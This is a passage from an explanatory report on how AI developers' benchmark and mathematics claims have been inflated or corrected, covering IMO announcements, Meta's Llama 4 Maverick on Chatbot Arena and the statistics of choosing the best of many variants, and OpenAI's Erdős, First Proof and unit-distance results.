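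*OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* (Edwards, 2025) reports that DeepMind had been preparing to announce on the agreed date but moved its announcement forward after OpenAI's. Hassabis said the company had received permission, so it doesn't appear to have broken its word, but it announced a week earlier than planned. Harmonic kept to the agreed date of 28 July.

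The embargo depended on the companies' goodwill, because they could run their models on the problems without the IMO's help and the organisers could withhold little except an official grade. OpenAI announced its result first, without an official grade, an example of how competition can reward an early announcement. Other contests had the same problem. The organisers of the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming competition, had signed no agreements with the AI companies taking part that July, according to IOI's *IC 2025 Jul Minutes* (2025). Its committee resolved to work with the companies as much as possible so that AI would not "chew up the headlines".

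### The arrangement in 2026

In July 2026 the IMO took place in Shanghai, and the organisers again marked proofs from AI companies. The companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and they had a set time to submit their answers, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026). Xiaohongshu (RedNote), a Chinese social media company, said the rules also banned any human intervention. These conditions address some of Tao's concerns, but Xiaohongshu was itself an entrant, and its description doesn't explain how the organisers enforced the ban.

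The event closed on Monday 20 July. By the following evening, Huawei had announced a perfect score of 42. 财讯网 (2026) reported in *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* that Huawei had entered at the IMO's invitation, and it quoted Dolinar's congratulations on the score. On Wednesday, Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that Xiaohongshu (RedNote) had also scored 42.

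The students had the attention to themselves for about a day before the companies announced their results. The organisers probably did not ask for a week's delay again, or they gave permission early. Otherwise, both companies would have broken the agreement. Huawei quoted the IMO's president, and the reports mention neither a waiting period nor a complaint.

Huawei claimed the first perfect score by an AI agent, a system that can carry out a series of steps and use tools. Xiaohongshu claimed the first perfect score by a large language model under the IMO's official judging. Chen's headline credited Xiaohongshu with the first, although Huawei's result had come out the evening before.

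The two scores of 42 are not directly comparable with the scores of 35 from 2025. Huawei built its agent for competitions, and the agent could use outside tools for algebra and geometry, according to 钟's *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛* (2026). The 2025 models had no such tools. The problems also change every year, and in 2026 a student needed only 29 points for gold, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026).

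A contest can publish more of its test setup. The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence issued written rules for a track open to AI models in August 2026 (IOAI, 2026). The rules gave each model six hours for every set of three problems and limited entrants to 50 submissions per problem. A fixed software environment scored every entry. This is easier to arrange for tasks that a computer can mark than for proofs in ordinary language.

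Xiaohongshu released a model called dots3-note Preview on 14 August, and some coverage credited it with the perfect IMO score of 42. Van Weelie (2026) corrected this in *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview*. The 42 came from a separate branch of the model, run inside an internal harness that repeatedly generated proofs and used tools to assess and improve them. As with o3, the public version was not the one that had earned the score.

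## Meta's Llama 4 and the Chatbot Arena ranking

On 5 April 2025 Meta released two AI models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. It promoted Maverick with a score from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by LMArena (now called Arena) that ranks models by visitors' votes. A different version of Maverick had earned the score, and, as with o3, the public could not use that version. The case also drew attention to developers' wider practice of testing many versions in private and publishing the score of one.

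### How votes become a rating

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site then reveals the names. Only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. The site has no list of correct answers to check votes against, and visitors may prefer an answer because it is right, long, friendly or neatly laid out.

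Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from paired contests. On the scale Arena uses, which resembles the Elo ratings of chess players, the chance that model A beats model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)),

where *R*_A and *R*_B are the two ratings. A 10-point lead means winning 51.4% of the time, and a 100-point lead means winning 64%. The method takes the strength of opponents into account, so it can compare two models that have never met.

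Small leads take many votes to establish. With 1,200 votes against opponents of known strength similar to its own, a model's win rate has a standard error of about 1.44 percentage points, or about 10 rating points. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model, and usually collects more.

### The version that came second

Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), credited Maverick with a "best-in-class performance to cost ratio" and cited "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported that the score put that version second, below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above OpenAI's GPT-4o.

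Researchers soon noticed that the experimental version differed from the Maverick that people could download. On 8 April Willison (2025) quoted a statement in which Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the model's answers as long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. With Arena's "style control", a statistical adjustment for features such as length and formatting, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth.

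Arena then tested the released Maverick, which ranked 32nd as of 12 April. The rank alone makes the model look worse than it was, because many models had nearly equal scores. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places it 15th of the 101 models in Epoch's index at the time of release. The released Maverick was a respectable model, but it did not rank second in anything Arena measured.

Meta told The Verge that it experimented with all kinds of versions and that the one on Chatbot Arena was optimised for chat, according to heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate accusation that Meta had trained the models on test questions. He attributed the uneven quality that users reported to hosting services that were still setting the models up. That may explain some complaints, but not the gap between the two entries on Chatbot Arena, which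 were different models.

Yann LeCun later told the Financial Times, as he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, that the results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Meta's announcement supports his account for Chatbot Arena. His remark is not evidence that Meta trained on test questions.

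### Why the word "experimental" did not warn readers

Meta disclosed that the score belonged to an experimental chat version, and heise noted that Arena did not specifically forbid customised models. Interconnects' *Llama 4*, a critical newsletter article, called the results "fake", which is too strong. Real visitors had voted for the answers, though these came from a model that Meta was not releasing.

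The disclosure was easy to miss. The Verge described it as fine print, and in the announcement it was half a clause in a sentence praising Maverick. Two bullets later, Meta invited readers to download "the Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick models today". Meta did not explain there how the chat version differed from the download, or mention that Arena had not yet rated the download. Voters preferred the experimental version, but a reader could easily have taken "experimental" to mean an early build of the same model, which would normally be worse than the finished product.

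The claim about cost was also flawed because it combined the chat version's performance with the released version's low price. Customers usually pay by the token, so the chat version's longer answers would have cost more.

Arena is partly responsible, because it listed the experimental model on its public leaderboard. It later said it had always published results only for publicly available models, which is hard to reconcile with that listing. Its moderators apologised, according to AiNews' *Meta's Maverick AI Falls Short in LM Arena Benchmark Rankings*.

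### Twenty-seven private variants

Later that April, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that Meta had tested 43 private variants, 27 on the main leaderboard and 16 on the leaderboard for image understanding. On the main leaderboard, the researchers also counted 10 private variants from Google and none from academic laboratories. They analysed about 2 million battles from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 providers. To find unreleased models, they also collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and recorded the models' answers about their own identity.

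The paper acknowledges that eight of its 13 authors worked for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard. They did not have the private variants' scores, so nobody outside Meta and Arena could tell whether the experimental Maverick scored highest of the 27, though Meta presumably took the scores into account when choosing it.

Singh and colleagues also criticized developers' unequal access to Arena data. Each battle gives a developer real users' prompts, and Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data. In an experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to human votes. That objection is fair, although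 the paper reports a 98.6% correlation between the ArenaHard and Arena rankings.

Arena also objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models' share of the leaderboard, saying the true share was 40.9%. The difference is mostly a matter of definition. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models whose weights anyone can download, which together come close to Arena's number.

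The two sides also disagreed about whether private testing was a secret privilege. Arena pointed out that LMSYS (2024), the research group then running the leaderboard, had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024. Arena said that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine for Cohere, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI, though this comparison left out Meta. But Arena also promised to state "explicitly" in a future policy that providers could test several variants. Providers could therefore have known that private testing existed, but they might have had to ask whether they could run many tests at once.

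### How choosing the best score inflates it

Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants, each with a true rating of 1400, and each test has a standard error of 10 points. Any given variant has a 2.3% chance of scoring 1420 or higher, but the chance that at least one of the 27 does so is about 46%. The highest score will average 1420, so if the developer publishes only that score, it will be 20 points too high on average, even though every test was fair.

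The size of the bias depends on the number of variants and the noise in their scores. With the same 10-point standard error, the best of two scores is about 6 points too high on average, the best of ten about 15 and the best of 50 about 22. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first few extra variants. A model with a 20-point lead over another is expected to win only 53% of their battles, but where scores are close, 20 points can raise a model several places in the ranking.

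Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models to Chatbot Arena. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Arena objected that the difference was ordinary noise because the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped. Those margins imply a standard error of about 10 if they are the usual 95% intervals. Arena was right that the difference was noise, but a developer exploits that noise by publishing the higher score.

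Arena had a stronger objection to the paper's simulated gains. The paper is inconsistent about their size, giving about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. The results depend on how much the researchers chose to let the simulated scores vary. A 100-point gain from ten equally good variants would require a standard error of about 65 points, far more than Chatbot Arena's. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The simple calculation above gives 14 for the same case, so Arena's figure is plausible.

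In practice the variants will differ in quality, so choosing the highest scorer also finds a better model. Arena made this point in defence of pre-release testing, and The Decoder quoted it as saying that helping models suit millions of people's preferences is "a positive thing". Suppose the 27 true ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points, equal to the standard error of each test. The winner will then score about 28 points above the average variant, half from higher quality and half from luck.

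New votes gradually reduce the bias from a lucky score. If Arena pools old and new votes, an equal number of new votes halves the bias, and nine times as many cut it to a tenth. New votes don't correct for a developer tuning one version to please voters and releasing another. That was probably the larger problem in Maverick's case, since the two versions wrote in visibly different styles.

### Testing whether a published lead could be luck

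Outsiders usually don't know how many variants a developer tried, so they can't simply subtract the bias. In September 2026, Yang and Chen proposed in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* asking instead how many hidden variants it would take to make a published lead unconvincing.

Their method starts with the lead over a particular rival, divided by its standard error. Call the result *z*. Next, they suppose that the developer tested *k* variants and that none was truly better than the rival. Luck is most likely to produce a large lead when all the variants are exactly as good as the rival, so they calculate the probability for that case:

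P(best lead ≥ *z*) = E[1 − Φ((*z* − √*r* *H*) / √(1 − *r*))^*k*].

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, *r* is the correlation between the variants' leads, and *H* is a standard normal variable for the luck they share. For a given *H*, the Φ term is the chance that one variant's lead stays below *z*, and raising it to the power *k* gives the chance that all *k* leads do. Subtracting this from one and averaging over *H* gives the chance that at least one lead reaches *z*. The largest *k* that keeps this probability at or below 5% is the number of hidden variants the claim can withstand.

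The correlation matters because variants of one model tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so 27 variants are less likely to produce a high score by luck than 27 unrelated models. A single test needs a *z* of 1.645 to pass at the 5% level. For 27 variants, Yang and Chen calculate the following thresholds, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between each variant and the rival.

| Correlation between variants' scores | Lead needed, in standard errors | Equivalent number of independent tries |
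| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14.0 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9.2 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 |

An auditor who knows nothing about the correlation can use the Bonferroni correction, a standard and cautious adjustment for multiple tests, which requires 2.90.

Yang and Chen applied the method mainly to the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average accuracy on six benchmarks. They examined 394 cases in which a model from one provider ranked directly above a model from another. Only three of these leads passed even the ordinary significance test, which assumes a single try, and the median *z* was 0.17. Hidden selection hardly mattered for the other 391, because the data could not show that the higher-ranked model was better even before accounting for selection.

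Of the three that passed, first place (*z* = 2.61) keeps its lead under the correction, with a correlation of 0.56, if the developer tried five variants but not if it tried 20. Second place (*z* = 3.26) passed the Bonferroni correction, although the model and its rival were too alike for the main method to apply. Third place (*z* = 1.81) loses its support if the developer tried as few as three variants. On the leaderboard's second version, one lead (*z* = 3.01) survived every adjustment in the main audit.

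The right correlation is hard to choose because it depends on what would change if the test were repeated. In one family of five variants that Yang and Chen trained themselves, the correlation was about 0.90 across individual questions but only 0.46 for the average score. The average gave equal weight to a large general-knowledge test and a much smaller mathematics test. The mathematics test was noisier and the variants' results differed more on it, so it accounted for 91% of the average's variance. An auditor who used 0.90 for the average would be far too lenient. Yet when Yang and Chen treated whole subjects in the knowledge test, rather than single questions, as the units that vary by chance, the correlation for the average rose to 0.92.

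They also tried the method on 135,632 public Chatbot Arena battles. Scores of models from the same provider were almost uncorrelated there, at least partly because each model's rating comes from separate battles. Testing extra variants therefore raises the best score by chance almost as much as it would if the scores were fully independent. The lead for first place (*z* = 2.47) would be statistically significant if the provider had tested only one model, but not if that model were the best of 27. The experimental Llama 4 model was in the top ten, but its *z* of 1.0 would not be significant even if Meta had tested no other models.

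These results concern published claims and do not show how any developer behaved. A lead that fails the test might still be genuine, and the method does not estimate how many variants a developer tried. The figure of 27 comes from Meta's tests on Chatbot Arena, and Yang and Chen applied it to the Open LLM Leaderboard only as an example. Their correlations come from public models and variants they trained themselves, and these models may not resemble a leading company's private variants.

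The method also assumes that the developer fixed its set of variants before seeing any results. That assumption is doubtful on Chatbot Arena, because Arena gives developers conversation data from private tests to help them improve their models. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask for the number of candidates and a record of how the developer chose them. Singh and colleagues had gone further, calling for a limit of perhaps three private variants at a time and publication of every score. TechCrunch reported that Arena rejected publishing scores for models the public could not try. That objection doesn't apply to publishing the number of variants.

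### Arena's rules now

Arena changed its rules in stages. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, as revised in 2025, stated that all providers could test multiple variants before release. It also provided for a public list of retired models from 15 June 2025. Singh and colleagues had earlier found that 205 models had quietly stopped appearing in battles, while the official list of retired models had only 47.

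Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, limits the leaderboard to models that the public can use. A developer can get a score shortly before release if it lets visitors chat with the model on Arena's site and publicly commits to a full release within two weeks. It must also confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can be retested. These rules would have kept the experimental Maverick off the leaderboard or removed it within days. They are also firmer than ARC Prize's policy, which does not promise a retest.

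The 30 April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* let providers choose a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message) when Arena tested a public model. This option could have let a developer adjust a model's style for voters. The current version no longer mentions the option.

Developers can still test several variants anonymously and withdraw any of them before its rating has settled. But once testing of a public model begins, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the result. If a score includes votes from private testing, Arena labels it "preliminary" until the model has collected enough new votes after release. In 2025 Arena had planned to require 2,000 new votes, but only if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The label now applies regardless of how many variants the developer tested, but the policy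 does not set the number of new votes required. It also does not require Arena or the developer to disclose the number of variants tested.

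## OpenAI's claims on open mathematics problems, October 2025 to May 2026

Choosing the best of many attempts can inflate a leaderboard rating but can't make a wrong proof correct. Claims to have solved mathematics problems go wrong in other ways. The solution may have been published years ago, people may have done part of the work that the developer credits to its model, or the proof may contain an error that takes experts days to find. OpenAI's announcements between October 2025 and May 2026 ran into all three difficulties.

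### The Erdős post of October 2025

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, ranging from curiosities to questions central to number theory and combinatorics. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, catalogues them on a website that marks each as open or solved.

One evening that October, Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University was browsing the site and thought that problem 339 looked too easy to still be open. He typed it into ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. As Howlett (2026) recounts in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*, Sawhney then contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave from academia to work for OpenAI. Together they used ChatGPT to find existing solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

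eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) traces how the description of this work changed. On 12 October Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search". He put "solved" in quotation marks and explained that the model had realised problem 339 was solved 20 years earlier. Sellke followed up by reporting ten problems that were "listed as open" and "significant partial progress" on 11 others. Then Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", all of them "open for decades".

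Bubeck's first post was accurate. Sellke's was also accurate for anyone who had read Bubeck's and knew what the listing meant. Weil changed "listed as open" to "previously unsolved", which was false. The phrase "found solutions" made the claim more misleading, because it can mean either working out solutions or looking them up.

Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that "open" on his site means only that he personally doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). Weil deleted the post, and OpenAI staff who had amplified it apologised.

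The Decoder pointed out that Bubeck had also used the phrase "found solutions", although he knew what GPT-5 had contributed. He deleted his post and said that people had misunderstood him. The critic Gary Marcus did not believe him. Only days before, Bubeck had publicly described the first result as a literature search. Readers who saw only the later post had no way to know that, but it makes carelessness a likelier explanation than an attempt to deceive.

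Some of the criticism was also exaggerated. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had taken answers from the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". In fact, the model had cited other people's papers, and Bloom himself called its searching useful and impressive.

The searches were difficult. Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper that poses many other problems and has roughly 700 citations, according to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), which OpenAI released in November. The problem numbers on Bloom's site date only from 2024, so nobody can use them to search the older literature. With GPT-5, a mathematician could enter the statement of the problem instead of guessing the right search terms. The researchers also used internal tools to run many queries in parallel and filter the replies. The paper described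 this work under the heading "Literature search", so OpenAI had published an accurate description about a month after Weil's post.

By February 2026, Howlett reported, AI tools had helped move about 100 problems on Bloom's list into the solved column, mostly by finding old papers. In at least two cases, a model had produced an original proof with little human input. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (January 2026) shows how to word such a claim. It credits an AI system called Aristotle with solving the problem autonomously, "with no prior literature found as of the date of this writing". That wording reports the outcome of a search up to a certain date, so it would remain true if an older proof turned up later.

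### First Proof and the label "likely correct"

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians tried to remove all doubt about earlier solutions with a project called First Proof. They chose ten questions from their own research that they had already answered, with proofs of about five pages or less, and had never put the answers online. On 5 February they published the questions and an encrypted copy of the answers, which they would unlock on 13 February.

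Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) stated in *First Proof* that their ten questions were not yet a benchmark, because there were too few of them and no formal grading scheme. They took no funding for the project and did no work for AI companies. The newsletter Silicon Reckoner remarked that, for once, the media could cover a mathematics and AI project that the industry had not sponsored.

The precautions against contamination only partly succeeded. An old sketch of a proof for problem 1 was still in an archived copy of its author's website, and someone had already published a proof nearly identical to the one for problem 9. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that public models gave the organisers a confident proof for every problem, but only those for problems 9 and 10 were correct. A model's confidence therefore told a developer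 almost nothing about whether a proof was correct, and the developer needed experts in ten different specialities to check them all.

OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems at midnight Pacific time at the end of 13 February. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that he and his colleagues believed six had "a high chance of being correct". Mathematicians soon pointed to possible gaps in at least one of the six. On 20 February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lowered the count to at least five (problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10). OpenAI had considered its answer to problem 2 "likely correct", but after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis, it believed the answer was wrong.

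One error in six doesn't discredit the label. If "a high chance" meant 90% for each proof, and errors in different proofs were unrelated, the chance of at least one wrong proof among the six would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. But OpenAI had not given a percentage, so even two or three failures might have been compatible with what it said. The label was useful mainly because it applied to numbered problems with published proofs, which outsiders could check one by one. OpenAI also published the attempts it did not vouch for, so readers could see how often the model had failed.

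They could not see how many attempts lay behind each answer, or exactly which model had produced it. OpenAI was still training the model during the challenge. The model solved problems 9 and 10 first and others as training continued, including problem 6 and, two days later, problem 4. Staff sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts. They asked it to expand or clarify some proofs after experts commented on them, and they passed material between the model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style. For some problems, people picked the best of a few attempts.

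OpenAI disclosed all of this. It called the supervision "limited", but conceded that the process was "not as clean as we would like". The suggestions about strategy and the human selection of proofs matter most. A mathematician who tells a model which approach to try again has contributed to the proof, much like the team leader in Terence Tao's example who hints at promising approaches. Since the models wrote convincing proofs whether or not the proofs were correct, choosing the correct one was a considerable part of the work. Scientific American reported that First Proof's rules disallowed human mathematical input, though the organisers later wrote that they had not enforced any rules. OpenAI's results are good evidence that its staff and an unfinished model could together produce about five correct proofs in a week, but weaker evidence of what the model could do alone.

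### Google's entry and its labels for autonomy

Google DeepMind entered Aletheia, an AI agent built on its Gemini 3 Deep Think model. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how Aletheia generates, checks and corrects a solution in a loop. It can also search the web to confirm that a theorem it cites exists. If its verifier finds a critical flaw, the agent starts again. According to *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*, the loop ends when the verifier accepts a solution or the agent reaches a preset limit on calls to the model. Software therefore made the selection that people had made for some of OpenAI's answers. InfoQ's *Google’s Aletheia Advances the State of the Art of Fully Autonomous Agentic* (2026) reported that Aletheia received the problems without human hints or dialogue.

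In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Lee, Bingham and colleagues claimed that Aletheia had solved six problems (2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10). They based this on the majority view of the experts who assessed the proofs, and disclosed that the experts disagreed about problem 8. They also published the raw prompts and outputs, so outsiders could inspect more of what the model wrote than OpenAI's account allowed, though they still had to trust that the record was complete.

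*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) examines two answers from Aletheia to problem 7 and classes one as valid and the other as invalid. The invalid answer contains two proofs. The first has a well-hidden fatal error, and the second depends on the first. Aletheia solved problem 7, but a user who received only the invalid answer would have had trouble finding the error.

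Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* later counted five proofs from OpenAI that appeared correct and six from Google, one of them in dispute. These counts matched the revised claims. Both systems solved problems 5, 9 and 10. Together they solved eight of the ten problems, including problem 2, which OpenAI had gotten wrong.

Google DeepMind's researchers have also proposed standard labels for mathematical results that involve AI. One scale would show how much of the work the AI system did, and another how new the result is. A "human-AI interaction card" would document who contributed what. Of six papers that used the AI agent Aletheia, the agent did essentially all the work in two, shared it with people in two and helped a little in the other two.

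Two scales are better than one because the word "solved" doesn't show how new a result is or how much human help it took. The October searches required little human mathematics, but the results were not new. For First Proof, OpenAI's model had to construct the proofs, though with human help that is hard to measure. The labels alone would not have prevented either dispute, since the developer would still assign them, and judging novelty requires a literature search like the one Bloom had been unable to complete by himself.

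### Why the second batch admitted only public models

The First Proof organisers turned their second batch into a formal benchmark. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues published the results in *First Proof Second Batch* on 10 June 2026.

| | First batch, February 2026 | Second batch, May and June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who ran the systems | The entrants | The organisers |
| Eligible systems | Any | Public models, and harnesses that call them |
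| Human help during the test | Unknown | Almost certainly none |
| Grading | Informal online discussion | Two or three expert referees for each solution |
| Money from AI companies | None | Unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic |

The organisers ran every system themselves to make the prompts and human involvement completely clear. They tested only public models because they wanted to inform mathematicians and the public about tools those people could use themselves if they had enough money. Anyone had to be able to use the model by 28 May. Entrants also had to let the organisers publish the code, outputs and logs, but not the underlying models.

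OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt, and teams from Princeton, UCLA and a partnership of ETH Zurich and Aarhus entered harnesses. Each system had 24 hours to answer ten new problems without further interaction. A technical fault left 39 solutions instead of 40. The organisers labelled the solutions with animal names instead of the systems' names, and 30 referees graded them much as they would journal submissions. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A mathematical gap counted as minor if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without another review.

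Between them, the four systems solved seven of the ten problems. That total overstates what a user would get from any one system. On two more problems, the best solution needed major revisions, and no system made substantial progress on the last, a problem in metric geometry. Costs ranged from $117 for ChatGPT's whole run to $4,799 for the UCLA harness.

The referees found that solutions often explained routine steps in great detail and glossed over the hardest ones, which helps to explain why developers and amateurs had misjudged so many proofs in February. The solutions also credited other people's work poorly. One solution to problem 2 in this batch followed a recent paper by Richard Schwartz almost line by line in places, down to the labels in its diagrams, and never cited it. The solution still passed because the organisers had told referees not to fail correct mathematics for poor citations.

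Donations from OpenAI and Anthropic helped pay for the problems and the grading, including modest research funding for referees. This is a conflict of interest, though the referees did not know which system had written each solution.

The ban on private models limited which claims the benchmark could settle. OpenAI's February claims were about a model that outsiders could not use, and eight days before the cut-off date the company announced a much bigger result from another such model.

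### The unit distance proof of May 2026

On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős found that a carefully scaled square grid gives about *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs, where *C* is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and he conjectured that it must do so in every arrangement.

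The model proved him wrong by showing that, for infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangements have at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The proof gave no value for δ, but the mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that 0.014 works.

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) explains the construction. It begins with a regular lattice of points in a high-dimensional space. The lattice comes from a number field, an extension of the ordinary fractions, and contains many elements whose coordinates all have size exactly 1. Adding one of these elements to a lattice point gives another lattice point. Each coordinate is a complex number, so keeping just one coordinate of every point places the points in a plane, where these two points lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős's grid uses the simplest field of this kind. The model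 used a sequence of ever larger fields, chosen so that the average number of points one unit away from each point grows as a fixed power of *n*.

The model had produced its answer about two weeks before the announcement. In the meantime, OpenAI privately asked mathematicians to verify it, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. Nine of them wrote the companion paper without the company's direct involvement, and OpenAI published it alongside the result. One of the nine was Bloom, who had rebuked Weil in October.

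The review was commissioned but unusually thorough. The nine mathematicians wrote their own simpler and more general version of the proof, which any reader can check. *Beyond the Library* (2026), a later project, formalized the argument in 14,831 lines of Lean, assuming two established theorems from earlier work. A separate Lean version relies on the same two theorems. The result is correct, and readers can verify it without trusting OpenAI or its reviewers.

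The claim that AI solved the problem "autonomously" is harder to check. Scientific American reported that no outside expert had seen the model's original output, only an edited version of its train of thought. Alon and colleagues say in a footnote that the model generated the proof in one shot, and that people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the exposition. The reviewers worked from the revised proof. They were well qualified to judge the mathematics but had to rely on OpenAI's account of how it was produced.

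OpenAI published an abridged chain of thought and the model's success rates on this problem with different amounts of computing. The success rates suggest that the result was more than a single lucky run. But the company found the proof while testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems, and its announcement doesn't give the size of the collection or the number of problems the model failed to solve.

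The nine reviewers corrected the record on credit. One of them, Melanie Matchett Wood, said they had recognised very similar ideas in the literature that the model had not credited. She said this omission would be "professional malpractice" in a human who knew of the earlier work. The companion paper traces the crucial ideas to several earlier groups of number theorists, though applying them to this problem was new.

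They also differed over how impressive the result was. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, wrote that no earlier AI-generated proof had come close to its standard. Wood thought the assembled experts would have found the counterexample themselves if they had spent the same time looking. Daniel Litt, also one of the nine, said the model had been lucky to find a case where experts had missed something, but guessed that such cases are "actually not that rare". None of these views contradicts OpenAI's claim to have settled a famous problem.

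### Whether OpenAI had learned

Smithsonian Magazine wrote that OpenAI "appears to have been more careful" in May than in October, and it clearly had been. A call to Bloom would have prevented the October mistake, and by May he was reading the proof before the public heard of it. In the months between, OpenAI openly withdrew a claim within a week, asked the First Proof organisers for a more rigorous experiment, and then entered one on their terms.

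Some of this may reflect changes in personnel. Weil had left by May, according to the TechCrunch report quoted by Slashdot, and Sawhney had joined. The October mistake arose when an executive summarised work that others had done and understood, so involving those people more closely in the announcement would have helped even without a new company rule.

The circumstances also differed. First Proof entries would count for little once the answers became public on a fixed date, so OpenAI had to publish before experts could finish checking. It could choose when to announce the unit distance result. For that result, it also had a single proof that it had good reason to believe, and praise from leading mathematicians would make the announcement more persuasive. Commissioning a review is an easy decision under those conditions. The review would be better evidence of OpenAI's habits if the company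 had been less sure of the result or had let reviewers see the failures.

OpenAI's next large batch of results came around 1 August 2026, when *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an internal version of the company's forthcoming Astra model. OpenAI supplied a Lean proof for each result, stated that people had helped prepare the manuscripts, and took responsibility for correctness. As Willison noticed, OpenAI again did not disclose how many problems the model had failed to solve.

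The original announcement also said the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Experts objected within days, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, said the sphere-packing result depended on an argument from a 2016 paper of his, which the model had presented as its own. He accused OpenAI of deliberately running over other people's work. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge found that a key step in another result combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit, and he blamed the company's publicity.

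Fournier-Facio's explanation also fits the October case. Both times, the researchers had described the work more accurately than the announcement did, and the false or doubtful part was about other people's earlier work, which cannot be checked with a Lean proof. OpenAI had become much better at verifying its proofs before announcing them, but it still corrected its account of the earlier literature only after outside mathematicians complained.

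## The Navier–Stokes proof and the race to announce it

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the motion of fluids. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000 with a $1 million prize for each. The proof is correct, and anyone can check it by computer, but it still caused a dispute. About twelve hours earlier, two mathematicians who had been using OpenAI's products for closely related work had rushed out their own results, along with an account of their dealings with the company.

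OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) makes three claims that need different kinds of evidence: that the theorem is true, that an unreleased model steered by people produced the proof, and that neither the researchers nor the model had seen the two mathematicians' unpublished work. Outsiders can check the first claim, but they have to take OpenAI's word for most of the other two.

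### What OpenAI proved

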